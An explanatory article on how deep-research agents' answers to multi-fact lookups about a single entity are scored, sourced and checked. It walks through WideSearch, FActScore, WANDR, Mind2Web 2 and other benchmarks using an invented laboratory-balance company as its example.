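# Deep-research agents on lookups of many facts about one entity: how answers are scored, sourced and checked

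## What is a multi-attribute lookup, and in what ways can its answer be wrong?

A deep-research agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that repeatedly searches the web and reads pages, then writes one answer, usually with citations. Google launched such a product in late 2024 and OpenAI launched another in February 2025 (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, *Characterizing Deep Research*, 2025). Perplexity, xAI and several open-source projects soon followed. People use these agents for market surveys and literature reviews, and also for a simpler task, the multi-attribute lookup, which collects a set of separate facts about one company, person, product or place. For example, an analyst might ask for a supplier's founding year, head office, chief executive and revenue. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of finance agents, includes a class of requests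 for structured company profiles, ranging from an overview and financials to competitive positioning and strategic moves.

The entity is the thing the facts are about, and an attribute is a property requested of it. A cell is one attribute of one entity, with the value the agent gives, and a row is all the cells for one entity. When the agent writes prose, the equivalent of a cell is a claim, which is one checkable statement taken from the text.

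### How an agent compiles its answer

Language models could use search results before deep-research agents appeared. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model, which writes from them. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, contrast this fixed sequence with a closed loop, in which the agent plans its queries, gathers information, updates a working memory of what it has found, and repeats these steps before writing a cited answer.

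*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes one such loop. The system divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. For a company profile, an orchestrator would first turn the request into tasks, each consisting of a search query and a short note on what to look for. Reader agents then copy relevant snippets from the retrieved pages in parallel, tagging each snippet with an identifier computed from the page's web address. An aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a short report, and should also remove duplicates and either reconcile conflicts or flag them. The orchestrator checks what is still missing and issues new tasks, unless it has enough information or has reached its computing limit. Finally, a writer combines the short reports into one answer and turns the identifiers into a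 list of references.

The writer in this design works from notes made from other notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) find much the same division of roles in leading open-source systems and compare it to a game of telephone, because both content and citations can degrade at each handover. An error can also affect only one of them, so a correct founding year may reach the final answer with the wrong citation identifier beside it.

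Less is public about how the commercial products work. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks, which learned to plan multi-step searches, backtrack, and cite specific sentences or passages. At launch, a request took 5 to 30 minutes.

### A table with one row

In a lookup, the user decides beforehand what the answer must contain. Most of the values are easy to recognise once found, and the difficulty is getting every one right. People also ask the same agents to search for a single hidden fact. For example, Java and colleagues' test set includes a question about which flight incident involved an airliner making an unusually high number of go-arounds before landing safely, and nearly all the work is in finding the incident. A third kind of task is the open-ended report, such as a survey of a research field, where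 the contents aren't fixed in advance and quality is partly a matter of taste. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar three-way contrast and attributes the difficulty of wide collection to sheer volume.

The difficulty of a lookup depends as much on how the facts are spread across the web as on the question. Java and colleagues point out that a request that looks like research does not require research if one page already holds the whole answer. An agent is hardly necessary for looking up a famous company with a good encyclopedia entry, but may well be necessary for a private firm whose details are scattered across a company register, a few press releases and an outdated business directory.

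Most of the relevant studies use tables with many rows, but the formal task in WideSearch shows why they still bear on a lookup about one entity. The agent receives a question and a set of column headings, and must identify every entity that belongs in the table and fill in each attribute for each entity. One sample question asks for the minimum grades that Ivy League universities in the United States and Group of Eight universities in Australia require for a master's programme in civil engineering. The agent must work out that this means sixteen universities, then fill sixteen rows. If the user names a single university, the agent has almost no identifying to do, unless the name is shared, and it fills one row instead of sixteen. A study of large tables therefore measures how well agents fill in attributes, which is what matters here, but its results also include errors in finding the entities,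 which a reader has to subtract.

The cells must also be of the same kind, which a grid does not guarantee. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks that ask eight questions about each of eight entities, and grades all 64 cells independently. But only one question in eight asks for a value that a primary document directly discloses. The others require calculation, reasoning about scenarios, or a decision about conflicting or absent evidence. An overall score on such a grid is therefore a rather poor measure of performance on plain lookups.

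### Two questions about every cell

Whether a value is true and whether the cited page supports it are separate questions, and treating an answer to one as an answer to the other causes a good deal of confusion.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition of support. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The passage need not contain the statement word for word. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out. It supports the statement that he was 25 at the time, because the reader can do the subtraction. The definition deliberately leaves the question of whether the passage itself is correct or trustworthy to other measures. *RARR* (2022), which proposes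 a method for finding evidence for a model's text and revising the text to fit, also states that "attribution does not entail correctness".

The test works only on a complete statement. "He was 25 years old" doesn't name the person, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" still lacks a date. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes the few words a citation is attached to from the full claim. For example, an answer may attach its citation to "tallest", when the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Table cells give even less context. The entry "240" can be checked only if the row gives the company, the column gives "employees", and the year is given somewhere.

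In an invented example that later sections reuse, a user asks for eight facts about Vellmark Instruments, a maker of laboratory balances. The agent fills seven cells and gets six right.

| Attribute | True value | Agent's value | Page cited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 1998 | 1998 | Company history page, which gives it | Right, supported |
| Founder | Ines Marlow | Ines Marlow | Company history page, which gives it | Right, supported |
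| Legal form | Private limited company | Private limited company | Register entry, which gives it | Right, supported |
| Main product | Laboratory balances | Laboratory balances | Product page, which gives it | Right, supported |
| Headquarters | York | Leeds | Undated directory page with the old address | Wrong, supported |
| Employees | 240 | 240 | Company home page, which gives no headcount | Right, unsupported |
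| Chief executive | Tomas Reyd | Tomas Reyd | A web address that never existed | Right, unsupported |
| Annual revenue | £31 million | "Not available" | None | Missing |

The headquarters cell is wrong even though the agent reported its source faithfully, because the company has moved and the directory still lists the old location. Comparing the cell with the cited page will not reveal the error. However, the same mistake can count as supported or unsupported depending on whether the page shows a date. Rashkin and colleagues interpret every statement relative to a time, so if the directory page were dated 2019, a strict reader could object that it supports "Leeds in 2019" and not "Leeds today".

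The headcount is correct, but the page cited for it does not contain it. If the agent took the figure from an interview in a trade magazine and then cited the home page, the value is mis-sourced, meaning that some source contains it but the cited one does not. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for scientific papers written by agents that run their own experiments. It separates numbers with no source in the agent's files from numbers that do occur there but belong to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files will accept the misattributed ones. The parallel is not exact, because a number from the wrong experiment is usually incorrect for the right one, whereas Vellmark does have 240 employees. The paper also warns against reading "not verified" as "false", which applies equally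 to lookups.

The chief executive's name rests on a fabricated reference, meaning that the cited address or document never existed. A dead link alone does not prove fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) takes every address that returns an error or fails to connect and looks it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The paper classes the address as stale if the archive holds a copy, since the page once existed and may have supported the value, and as hallucinated if not. The archive has gaps, so this method will class some real pages as hallucinated. An agent can also fabricate a quotation, citing a working link to a page that does not contain the quoted words.

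A cited page can also exist without supporting the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical questions for agents, checks whether each reference exists and whether it supports the claim. It argues that a real reference attached to the wrong claim misleads more than an obvious fake, because the identifier works and the reader becomes less careful. The second check allows a verdict of partial support, which a page that put Vellmark's staff at "more than 200" would probably receive.

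Vellmark's table has no cell that is both wrong and unsupported. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical example of this kind of error in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They separately check whether a citation's link opens, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. In their example, a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it doesn't support the claim. A wrong value can also be unsupported because the cited page doesn't address the matter at all.

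The agent wrote "not available" for Vellmark's revenue because it never opened the company's filed accounts, which give the figure. Writing this in place of a value is abstention, and here it amounts to an omission, as a blank cell or a dropped column would. If the company had published no revenue figure, "not available" would have been the correct answer. When no authoritative source discloses a quantity, Xie and colleagues give full marks for a justified "not available" and zero for any precise number. Checks that start from the citations also can't detect omissions, since a missing value has no citation to follow. This is one reason to measure completeness and support separately, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) do in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, a shared evaluation for systems that write cited answers.

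### Putting numbers on the example

Studies in this field often measure correctness by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the given values that are right, which for Vellmark is six of seven, or 86%. Recall is the share of the required values that the agent gave correctly, here six of eight, or 75%. The wrong headquarters lowers both, because the agent gave a wrong value and failed to give a required one, while the missing revenue lowers only recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that drops sharply when either is low. It equals twice the number of right values divided by the sum of values given and values required, here 12 divided by 15, or 0.80. An agent that correctly gave only the founding year would have perfect precision, a recall of one in eight, and an F1 of only 0.22.

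These figures don't take the citations into account. The citations support five of the seven facts in the Vellmark answer, or 71%, including the wrong headquarters. Only four of the eight requested facts are both correct and supported.

Suppose a careful user now deletes every value that its cited page does not support. The headcount and the chief executive are deleted, though both are right, and Leeds stays because its page supports it. Precision falls from 86% to 80%, recall from 75% to 50%, and F1 from 0.80 to 0.62. If the two unsupported values had been made up, the same rule would have raised precision. The rule's effect depends on how often unsupported values are false and how often supported ones are, and both rates depend on the agent.

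## How is an answer scored against a key of known facts?

The scores for Vellmark depend on a column of true values, which an ordinary user does not have. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, includes an answer key of true values. The tasks in WideSearch resemble a large set of lookups, and Wong and colleagues describe its scoring procedure in enough detail to follow an answer from the agent's table to the final score.

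### Where the WideSearch key comes from

The tasks began as real user queries, many of them vague. Annotators picked those that could become well-defined tables and rewrote them. The answers had to stay the same over time and regardless of the reader's location, be available to anyone through an ordinary search engine, and be definite enough to mark right or wrong. For each question, an annotator searched the web and compiled the answer table by hand, recording the time taken, the queries used and the pages consulted.

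Wong and colleagues then removed the easy questions. They dropped any that at least one of several strong language models answered completely without search, and any that the annotator had finished in under ten minutes or from fewer than ten pages. In a sample of 100 remaining tasks, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 pages. The average answer table has about 940 cells in English and 2,000 in Chinese. Many eight-fact lookups about a single company would not have passed the ten-minute and ten-page limits, so WideSearch is more useful for deciding how to score such lookups than for judging how hard they are.

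The last stage tested the scoring. The researchers collected a commercial agent's answer to each question and had it scored both automatically and by experts. If the two results agreed by less than 95%, the researchers revised the question or its key and repeated the test. The final set has 200 tasks on 18 topics, half in English and half in Chinese.

### From the agent's table to matched cells

Scoring starts with a format check. The answer must be a valid Markdown table (a plain-text layout that separates columns with vertical bars), and its headings must correspond to those in the key. The wording may differ, because a language model matches headings such as "Head office" and "Headquarters". An answer that fails the check scores zero, even if its facts are correct.

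Because of this rule, Wong and colleagues left out the dedicated deep-research products they had planned to test, which often returned a long report with several tables rather than the single table requested. They tested the ordinary web-browsing modes of three commercial assistants instead. An answer that scores zero for format may still have correct facts, and a user might not care about its layout.

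The next step pairs the agent's rows with the rows of the answer key. Each row is identified by one or more key columns (a database term unrelated to the answer key), such as the company's name in a table of companies. A language model first maps variants such as "Vellmark Instruments Ltd" to the form in the answer key, and the software then joins rows that share a name. An agent's row with no partner is a false positive, and an answer-key row with no partner is a false negative. If the model failed to recognise the longer form of Vellmark's name, the software would never compare the agent's values with the true ones, and all six correct facts would receive no credit.

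Once the rows are paired, the software compares them cell by cell, using a rule the annotators chose for each column. The documentation for EvalScope, a separate testing tool that reproduces the official WideSearch scoring, also lists steps that tidy text, extract numbers and standardise dates before the comparison. The examples in this table are invented.

| Rule | What it accepts | Example of a match |
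|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same text, after tidying | "private limited company" and "Private limited company" |
| Numeric | The same number, allowing for small differences in rounding or format | "1,240.0" and "1240" |
| Date | The same date in another format | "4 June 2011" and "2011-06-04" |
| Web address | The same link after standardising | A company's home page with and without a final slash |
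| Judge model | The same meaning in other words | "Precision scales for labs" and "Laboratory balances" |

The scoring rule can decide whether a correct answer counts. An exact-match rule would mark "Precision scales for labs" wrong if the key words it differently. A judge with loose instructions might accept "Laboratory equipment", although it is much less informative than the value in the key.

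Formatting differences can also cause problems while the key is being built. *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark of 228 tables that an automated pipeline builds and verifies, uses the same format-tolerant comparison to build the key and to grade answers. Without this tolerance, the pipeline would discard stable columns of dates and counts just because their formatting varied.

The judge model in WideSearch scores one column at a time. It receives the true values, the agent's values and a short criterion, for example that both should refer to the same entity, and scores each pair 0 or 1. In Wong and colleagues' sample output, "1mtokens" matches "1m", but "128ktokens" and an empty cell both get 0 against "200k".

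### Items, rows and whole tables

WideSearch reports three scores from these comparisons. The finest is the item score, where an item is a single cell. If *c* is the number of correct cells, *g* the number the agent gave and *k* the number in the answer key, then:

- precision *P* = *c* / *g*
- recall *R* = *c* / *k*
- F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2*c* / (*g* + *k*)

The row score uses the same formulas but counts rows, and a row is correct only if every cell in it is correct. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the whole table matches the key, with nothing missing, wrong or added.

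For Vellmark, *c* is 6, *g* is 7 and *k* is 8, so F1 is 0.80, as before. The success score is 0 because the headquarters is wrong and the revenue is missing. The item score also depends on two counting decisions unrelated to the agent.

The score depends on whether the company's name counts as an item. In the sample task in Wong and colleagues, a list of Taylor Swift's concerts, the date identifies the row but still counts as an item because it is also a required column. If Vellmark's name counts in the same way, the agent has 7 correct items out of 8 given and 9 required, and its F1 rises to 0.82 because it repeated a name the user had supplied.

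The other decision is whether to count "not available", which the agent wrote in the revenue cell, as a value given. The earlier calculation did not. If a scorer counted every cell in the table as given, *g* would equal *k* and precision would fall to equal recall.

| What counts | Correct | Given | Required | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attributes | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
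| Eight attributes and the name | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Eight attributes, with "not available" as a value given | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The row as a whole | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences are small here but grow as the request covers fewer facts. An agent that answered two questions about a named company and got both wrong would still have an F1 of 0.33 if the name counted as a correct answer. If a benchmark penalizes "not available" as much as a wrong value, an agent loses nothing by guessing, and the benchmark can't reward it for reporting that it found no figure.

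The row score is also less informative in a lookup about one entity. In a table of sixteen universities, an agent that completes twelve rows perfectly and makes one mistake in each of the other four has a row F1 of 0.75. With one row, the row F1 can only be 1 or 0, so it adds no information to the success score. Only the item score can distinguish an agent that got seven of Vellmark's facts right from one that got none.

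### Repeated runs

An agent may search differently each time it attempts a task, so Wong and colleagues run each task N times and summarise the results in two ways. The first, Avg@N, averages each of the three scores over the N runs. The second uses the best run. For the success score, this is Pass@N, the share of tasks that the agent solved perfectly at least once. For the item and row scores, it is Max@N, the agent's highest F1 on each task, averaged over all tasks.

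Suppose the agent looks up Vellmark four times, with an item F1 of 0.80 in three runs and all eight facts right in the other. Its average item F1 is 0.85 and its best is 1.00. Its average success rate is 25%, but its Pass@4, which counts a success in any of the four runs, is 100%. The differences can also be large on WideSearch, where the system with the highest average success rate scored 5.1% on that measure and 9.5% on Pass@4.

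The average is the relevant figure for someone who runs a request once. The best-of-N figure shows that the agent can find the facts, but a user could benefit only by telling which of the four answers is best, and here the scorer uses the key to do that. Comparing the four answers might help, though in this example three of them agree on the lower-scoring version.

### How far the automatic score matches a person's

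To test the scoring, Wong and colleagues took one commercial system's answer to each of the 200 tasks and had experts mark the cells against the key. They then ran the automatic procedure with four judge models. The choice among these judges seems to make little difference, since agreement with the experts ranged from 97.8% with Doubao-Seed-1.6 to 98.3% with o4-mini, and was 98.0% with GPT-4.1, the default judge.

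The figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers had already revised the questions and keys until automatic and human scores agreed on answers of the same kind. It also measures only agreement on whether an answer matches the key. If the key gave the wrong headquarters for Vellmark, the experts and the judge could agree and both mark the right answer wrong.

A 2% error rate in judging cells has little effect on an item score but can change a success score completely. In an average English table of 940 cells, about 19 would be misjudged, which can shift recall by at most two percentage points. But a single misjudged cell can make a perfect table count as a failure. For an eight-cell lookup, the chance of at least one misjudged cell would be about 15% if errors were independent (1 − 0.98⁸). Errors are more likely to cluster in columns with loosely worded values, so the actual share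 of affected answers is probably lower.

### Other units of scoring

WideSearch weights every cell equally and does not account for how the facts depend on each other. Three other benchmarks use different scoring rules, and each would give the Vellmark answer a different result.

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) requires the agent to find an entity's properties but scores only a number calculated from them. A program selects an entity from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and applies a formula to its recorded properties to get the answer. A language model then writes the question, describing the entity through at least three checked clues without naming it. In one example, the clues lead to the Chilean city of Los Ángeles, and the agent must find its population and area to calculate its density. The program discards questions that reveal the name or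 have more than one answer. It also discards questions that the model that wrote them solves too often, whether from memory or with search and other tools.

A question of this type about Vellmark might ask for revenue per employee, which is £31 million divided by 240, or about £129,000. The agent found the headcount but not the revenue, so it would score zero, the same as if it had found neither. A program can check the result without judging any wording, but the final number does not show which property was wrong, so Lee and colleagues also examine the steps. The strongest model they tested identified the entity 86% of the time but reached the right answer only 20% of the time, and the main obstacle was retrieving the properties. The questions were selected for their difficulty, so the 20% does not measure accuracy on ordinary lookups.

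LiveDRBench, a set of 100 tasks by Java and colleagues, accounts for the dependence between facts in its scoring. Its key consists of claims, each of which may have sub-claims that support or describe it. In one type of task, the agent must identify a material from its measured properties. The material's name is the claim, and the title of the paper reporting the measurements is the sub-claim.

Each claim gets an agreement score, usually 0 or 1, which the scorer multiplies by the average score of its sub-claims. A claim without sub-claims keeps its own score. A wrong material therefore scores zero even with the right paper, and the right material scores zero if the paper is wrong. Java and colleagues want to deny credit to a model that merely remembers the answer. Precision is the sum of the claim scores divided by the number of claims given, and recall is the same sum divided by the number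 of claims in the key. The full formula also allows more important claims to carry more weight. A stricter version uses the lowest claim score instead of the average, so one wrong or missing claim reduces the whole answer's score to zero.

Vellmark's table fits this scheme if each fact is a claim and its source is the only sub-claim. Four facts have both the right value and a page that gives it. The headquarters scores zero because its value is wrong, and the headcount and the chief executive score zero because of their sources. Precision is 4/7, recall is 4/8, and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.53. The drop can be just as large in practice. On the materials task, OpenAI's deep-research product had an F1 of 0.735 for paper titles and 0.504 for materials when they were scored separately, but 0.314 when both had to be right.

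The scorer compares the agent's source with the one in the key, so this is still not a test of support in the sense used here. A different page that also states the value would count as wrong unless someone had added it to the key. Java and colleagues reduce this problem by manually checking every claim the tested systems produce and adding the correct ones to the key. That is fair to the systems in the study, but a later system that finds another valid answer will lose marks until someone updates the key again.

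The third design treats an answer as a set of items, with no rows or columns. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions in 17 fields. Most of the questions require a complete list or answers to several sub-questions. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer, and the team then resolved any disagreements or discarded the question as ambiguous. The scorer compares the agent's set of distinct answers with the set in the key, using the same formulas as for cells. It uses a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match items that mean the same thing.

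The researchers calculate F1 for each question and then average it. They also place each answer in one of four categories:

- fully correct, when the two sets are the same
- fully incorrect, when they share nothing
- partially correct, when some of the required items are missing
- correct with extraneous answers, when everything required is there along with something wrong

The answer about Vellmark has an F1 of 0.80 and is partially correct. The last category is for hedged answers, such as naming both Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. Gupta and colleagues count such a response as a failure when a question has only one answer. That seems right for lookups too, because a user told that Vellmark's headquarters is in "York or Leeds" would still have to find out which.

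However, comparing sets works better for lists than for profiles. If the agent had swapped Vellmark's founder and chief executive, comparing tables cell by cell would show two errors, but comparing only the sets of names would show none, because the names would be the same.

The choice of score also has a large effect on the results. In January 2026, the two leading systems on DeepSearchQA, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent and GPT-5 Pro, had average F1 scores of 81.9% and 79.0%, but only 66.1% and 65.2% of their answers were fully correct. Much of the gap between the two measures came from answers that missed a few obscure items or included some that did not belong.

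### When the key goes out of date

If Vellmark moved from York to Hull after the key was written, an agent that found the new address would lose a mark, and one that relied on an old page would gain it. An outdated key can so result in a worse agent scoring higher than a better one. This is a particular risk for lookups because a company profile mixes fixed facts, such as the founding year, with others that may change within months.

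DRBencher takes its answers from a database that volunteers edit, and some of the entries are outdated. Expert annotators judged 76% of its question-and-answer pairs valid and traced 35% of the errors to outdated entries. Without those entries, the valid share would have been 84%. DRBencher can at least generate new questions from current data, whereas the maker of a fixed benchmark has to recheck old ones by hand.

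Changes to the web can also make a task easier while the right answer stays the same. A new article may gather all the required facts on one page, or someone may post the benchmark's answers online. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, on a single site for sharing models and data. A higher score a year later might reflect easier searching rather than a better agent.

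One remedy is to ask only questions with stable answers. WideSearch selects only such questions, and Gupta and colleagues tie theirs to a date or a fixed source, such as the 2020 census. The Vellmark request would become "Who was the chief executive on 1 January 2025?" The correct answer then stays the same, but Gupta and colleagues warn that sources may disappear or change substantially, so their key still needs periodic review. Restricting questions this way also excludes much of what users want from a lookup, which is usually the current value. Gupta and colleagues leave questions with changing answers, such as the present membership of a parliamentary committee, to future versions.

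The other remedy is to have agents search saved copies of web pages, which don't change. For *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) collected a large set of pages and built RetroSearch, which lets agents search and read the stored copies. Their benchmark has 89 tasks of eight types, and about 40% of the tasks come from research that their company, FutureSearch, had done for clients. The type nearest to a table of lookups asks the agent to compile a dataset with specified columns, for example the number of software developer jobs in the United States in each year from 2019 to 2023, with a source for each figure. Only seven tasks are of this type, with a median of about 15,000 stored pages each. Scoring varies by task type, and Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench*, a short guide to the benchmark's methods, lists precision, recall, F1 and a right-or-wrong mark.

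Bosse and colleagues found that agents searching stored pages through RetroSearch performed about as well as agents on the live web. This matters because a frozen web would be of little use for testing if agents behaved differently on it. In 2026, FutureSearch was still testing agents on a frozen collection of pages, by then with 2,386 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known.

A frozen collection has to contain the evidence for every answer in the key. If it left out Vellmark's filed accounts, no agent could find the revenue, and the scorer would count an honest "not available" as an omission. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this when they built a fixed collection for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that each ask for one obscure fact. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and told it to find pages supporting every clue. They dropped 124 questions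 because the model found no usable evidence, and 137 more because they failed to save one or more of the pages. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the rest, marking the passages that supported each clue and searching for replacements where the evidence was insufficient.

This left 830 questions, two-thirds of the original set. They may not be typical of that set, because they are the ones whose evidence a model or a student could find and save. To make the search realistic, Chen and colleagues added pages that came up in related web searches, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents.

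A fixed collection also allows researchers to change only the search tool. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer tool that matches texts by meaning. On the live web, where the search provider can change its ranking without notice, part of any difference between two agents may come from their search tools. Each BrowseComp-Plus question has a single hidden answer, so the size of the effect may be different for company profiles, but a lookup agent also depends on its search tool.

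A test can also combine frozen and live search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests agents that must not see anything published after a question's cut-off date. A frozen archive of older pages guarantees that but contains only what someone collected, while live search reaches far more pages but requires screening each one. The test therefore reserves half of each results list for archived pages and half for live pages that pass the screening. It does not replace live pages that fail, so some lists are shorter.

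## How can an answer be scored when there is no key?

Most people who use a deep-research agent have no answer key, and making one would mean doing the lookup by hand. Benchmark makers have the same problem when a task requires thousands of values or values that change every week. They can instead score an answer by looking for a source that supports each value. The score then depends on which sources count. Some methods compare the answer with a reference text chosen beforehand, some open the pages the agent cited, and some run a new search.

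### A fixed reference text: FActScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models to write biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. They split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, "Ines Marlow founded Vellmark in 1998" contains the facts that Marlow founded Vellmark and that it was founded in 1998. They scored these facts rather than whole sentences because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

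For an answer *y* and a reference text *C*, the score is:

*f*(*y*) = (atomic facts in *y* that *C* supports) / (all atomic facts in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether *C* supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that *C* does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well.

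Freelance annotators checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5% for support, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity's search assistant 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, but the results still show how much a support score depends on its rules. The annotators marked facts unrelated to the request as irrelevant, but those facts still count in the denominator. Without them, the search assistant would have scored about 85%.

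A fact also fails if Wikipedia does not mention it. The search assistant wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, and the annotators marked this as unsupported because his page did not mention it, although it may well be true. This rule is tolerable for famous people, but a small private company such as Vellmark might have no article, and then all seven of its values would fail.

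Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic scorer. It retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model decide whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best version of the scorer came within two percentage points of the human score. But this compares totals, where wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. Random labels would have come within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT, because that score was near 50%. A small error in the total therefore does not guarantee accurate judgments of individual facts, which a user needs when checking a single headcount.

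FActScore does not measure omissions, because its denominator contains only the facts that the model wrote. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Similarly, an agent that gave only Vellmark's founding year would score 100% if the source supported it. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score alongside the share of refusals and the average number of facts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT only 37.

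### Opening the cited pages: WANDR

In July 2026 the search company Perplexity released *WANDR* ("Wide ANd Deep Research"), a benchmark whose grader reads whatever pages the agent cites. It has 500 data-collection tasks, modelled on anonymised patterns from real use. Together they call for 170,495 records, with a median of 245 per task. A MarkTechPost article that gmagazine reposted describes the benchmark's design and results.

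A record consists of an item, a web address, excerpts quoted from that page, and an answer. The records in each task form a hierarchy. For example, company(*n*) → employee(*m*) → url(*k*) means *n* companies, *m* employees at each company and *k* pages for each employee, or *n* × *m* × *k* records in total. One released task requires at least 70 US companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, the agent must supply one authoritative page about the appointment and one page from a listing authority, for a total of at least 140 records.

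The grader merges different names for the same entity, removes duplicates and downloads each cited page again. It checks that the page is usable and within the scope of the task. It also checks that the quoted excerpts appear on the page and support every requirement. Each record then passes or fails as a whole. Downloading the page again exposes invented addresses and quotations, but a genuine page can also fail if it has changed or gone offline since the agent read it. The grader does not compare answers with a fixed key, though Perplexity notes that some tasks may include short rubrics or public records that the agent can't see.

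The results are combined up the hierarchy into soft and hard scores. Precision measures the quality of what the agent submitted, while recall also counts any missing items as zeros. The soft version gives partial credit for an incomplete member (a top-level item, such as a company), while the hard version gives credit only if everything beneath the member is correct.

Suppose a task asks for four makers of laboratory balances and two executives of each. The agent submits three makers. Both executives pass for two of them, but only one passes for the third. The soft total gives the third maker half credit and comes to 2.5, so precision is 2.5/3, recall is 2.5/4 and F1 is 0.71. The hard total gives it no credit and comes to 2, which lowers F1 to 0.57. If the only member were Vellmark with its eight attributes, a single failed record would reduce the hard score to zero, as with the row score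 in WideSearch.

Perplexity ran six production systems on all 500 tasks. The full configuration in its repository covers its own system and those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Exa and Parallel. These are the scores that gmagazine gives:

| System | Soft F1 | Hard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Search as Code | 0.363 | 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.249 | 0.072 |
| Best score among the other four | 0.121 | 0.035 |

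In Search as Code, the agent writes programs that run the searches, filter the results and remove duplicates. The agent took a median of 15 minutes per task and cost $5.20. A setting that allowed more effort raised its soft F1 to 0.447.

Some of these losses would not occur in a lookup about one named company. The systems delivered between 61% and 95% of the top-level items, but a user who names the company has already supplied that item. The evidence failures are more relevant to such a lookup. In Perplexity's own results, 41.4% of the pages missed a substantive requirement and 57.5% of the excerpts did not support the full claim. If both figures cover the same records, then in at least 16% of records the agent found an adequate page but copied the wrong passage from it, or too little. Search as Code had a soft F1 of 0.363 under the full check, and would have had 0.531 under a check of retrieval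 alone.

An excerpt may leave out the date or job title that the task required even when the value is correct, so neither failure rate measures how many values are false.

Perplexity sells the winning system, chose the tasks and wrote the grader. According to the repository, the grader downloads pages through Perplexity's own service, and an OpenAI model makes the judgments. If that service opens some sites more reliably than others, systems that cite those sites will benefit, and Perplexity's agent may be among them. Before the public release, Perplexity announced a score of 0.386 against 0.152 for the next best system, in posts that pulseaugur collected. The runner-up is much closer in the released results. The code is public, so anyone can rerun the tests, although a full run on all six systems would be expensive.

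### A tree of checks: Mind2Web 2

WANDR applies much the same checks to every record, whereas *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 tasks from Ohio State University and Amazon, has a separate scoring program for each task. Many of its answers change over time, such as which products a shop has in stock, so a fixed key would soon be out of date. The task requirements don't change, and the researchers turned them into a tree of yes-or-no checks. Some checks test correctness, which here means whether the answer meets the task's requirements. Others test attribution, which means whether the cited pages support the answer's claims.

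Each check at the bottom of the tree scores 0 or 1, and each node above combines the scores of its children. A child may be critical, meaning that the parent fails without it, or non-critical, meaning that it earns partial credit. The rule for a node is:

- if any critical child scores below 1, the node scores 0
- otherwise, the node scores the average of its non-critical children
- if all its children are critical and all of them pass, the node scores 1

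In a task about buying five pieces of furniture, staying within the budget is critical, and each piece earns partial credit. Every check in the wardrobe's node is critical, so a wardrobe that fails one earns nothing. Some checks also depend on earlier ones. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the program ignores the address when the paper is wrong. A lookup about a company with a common name could use the same rule, so that an answer about the wrong firm earns no credit for the founding year, even if the year is right for that firm.

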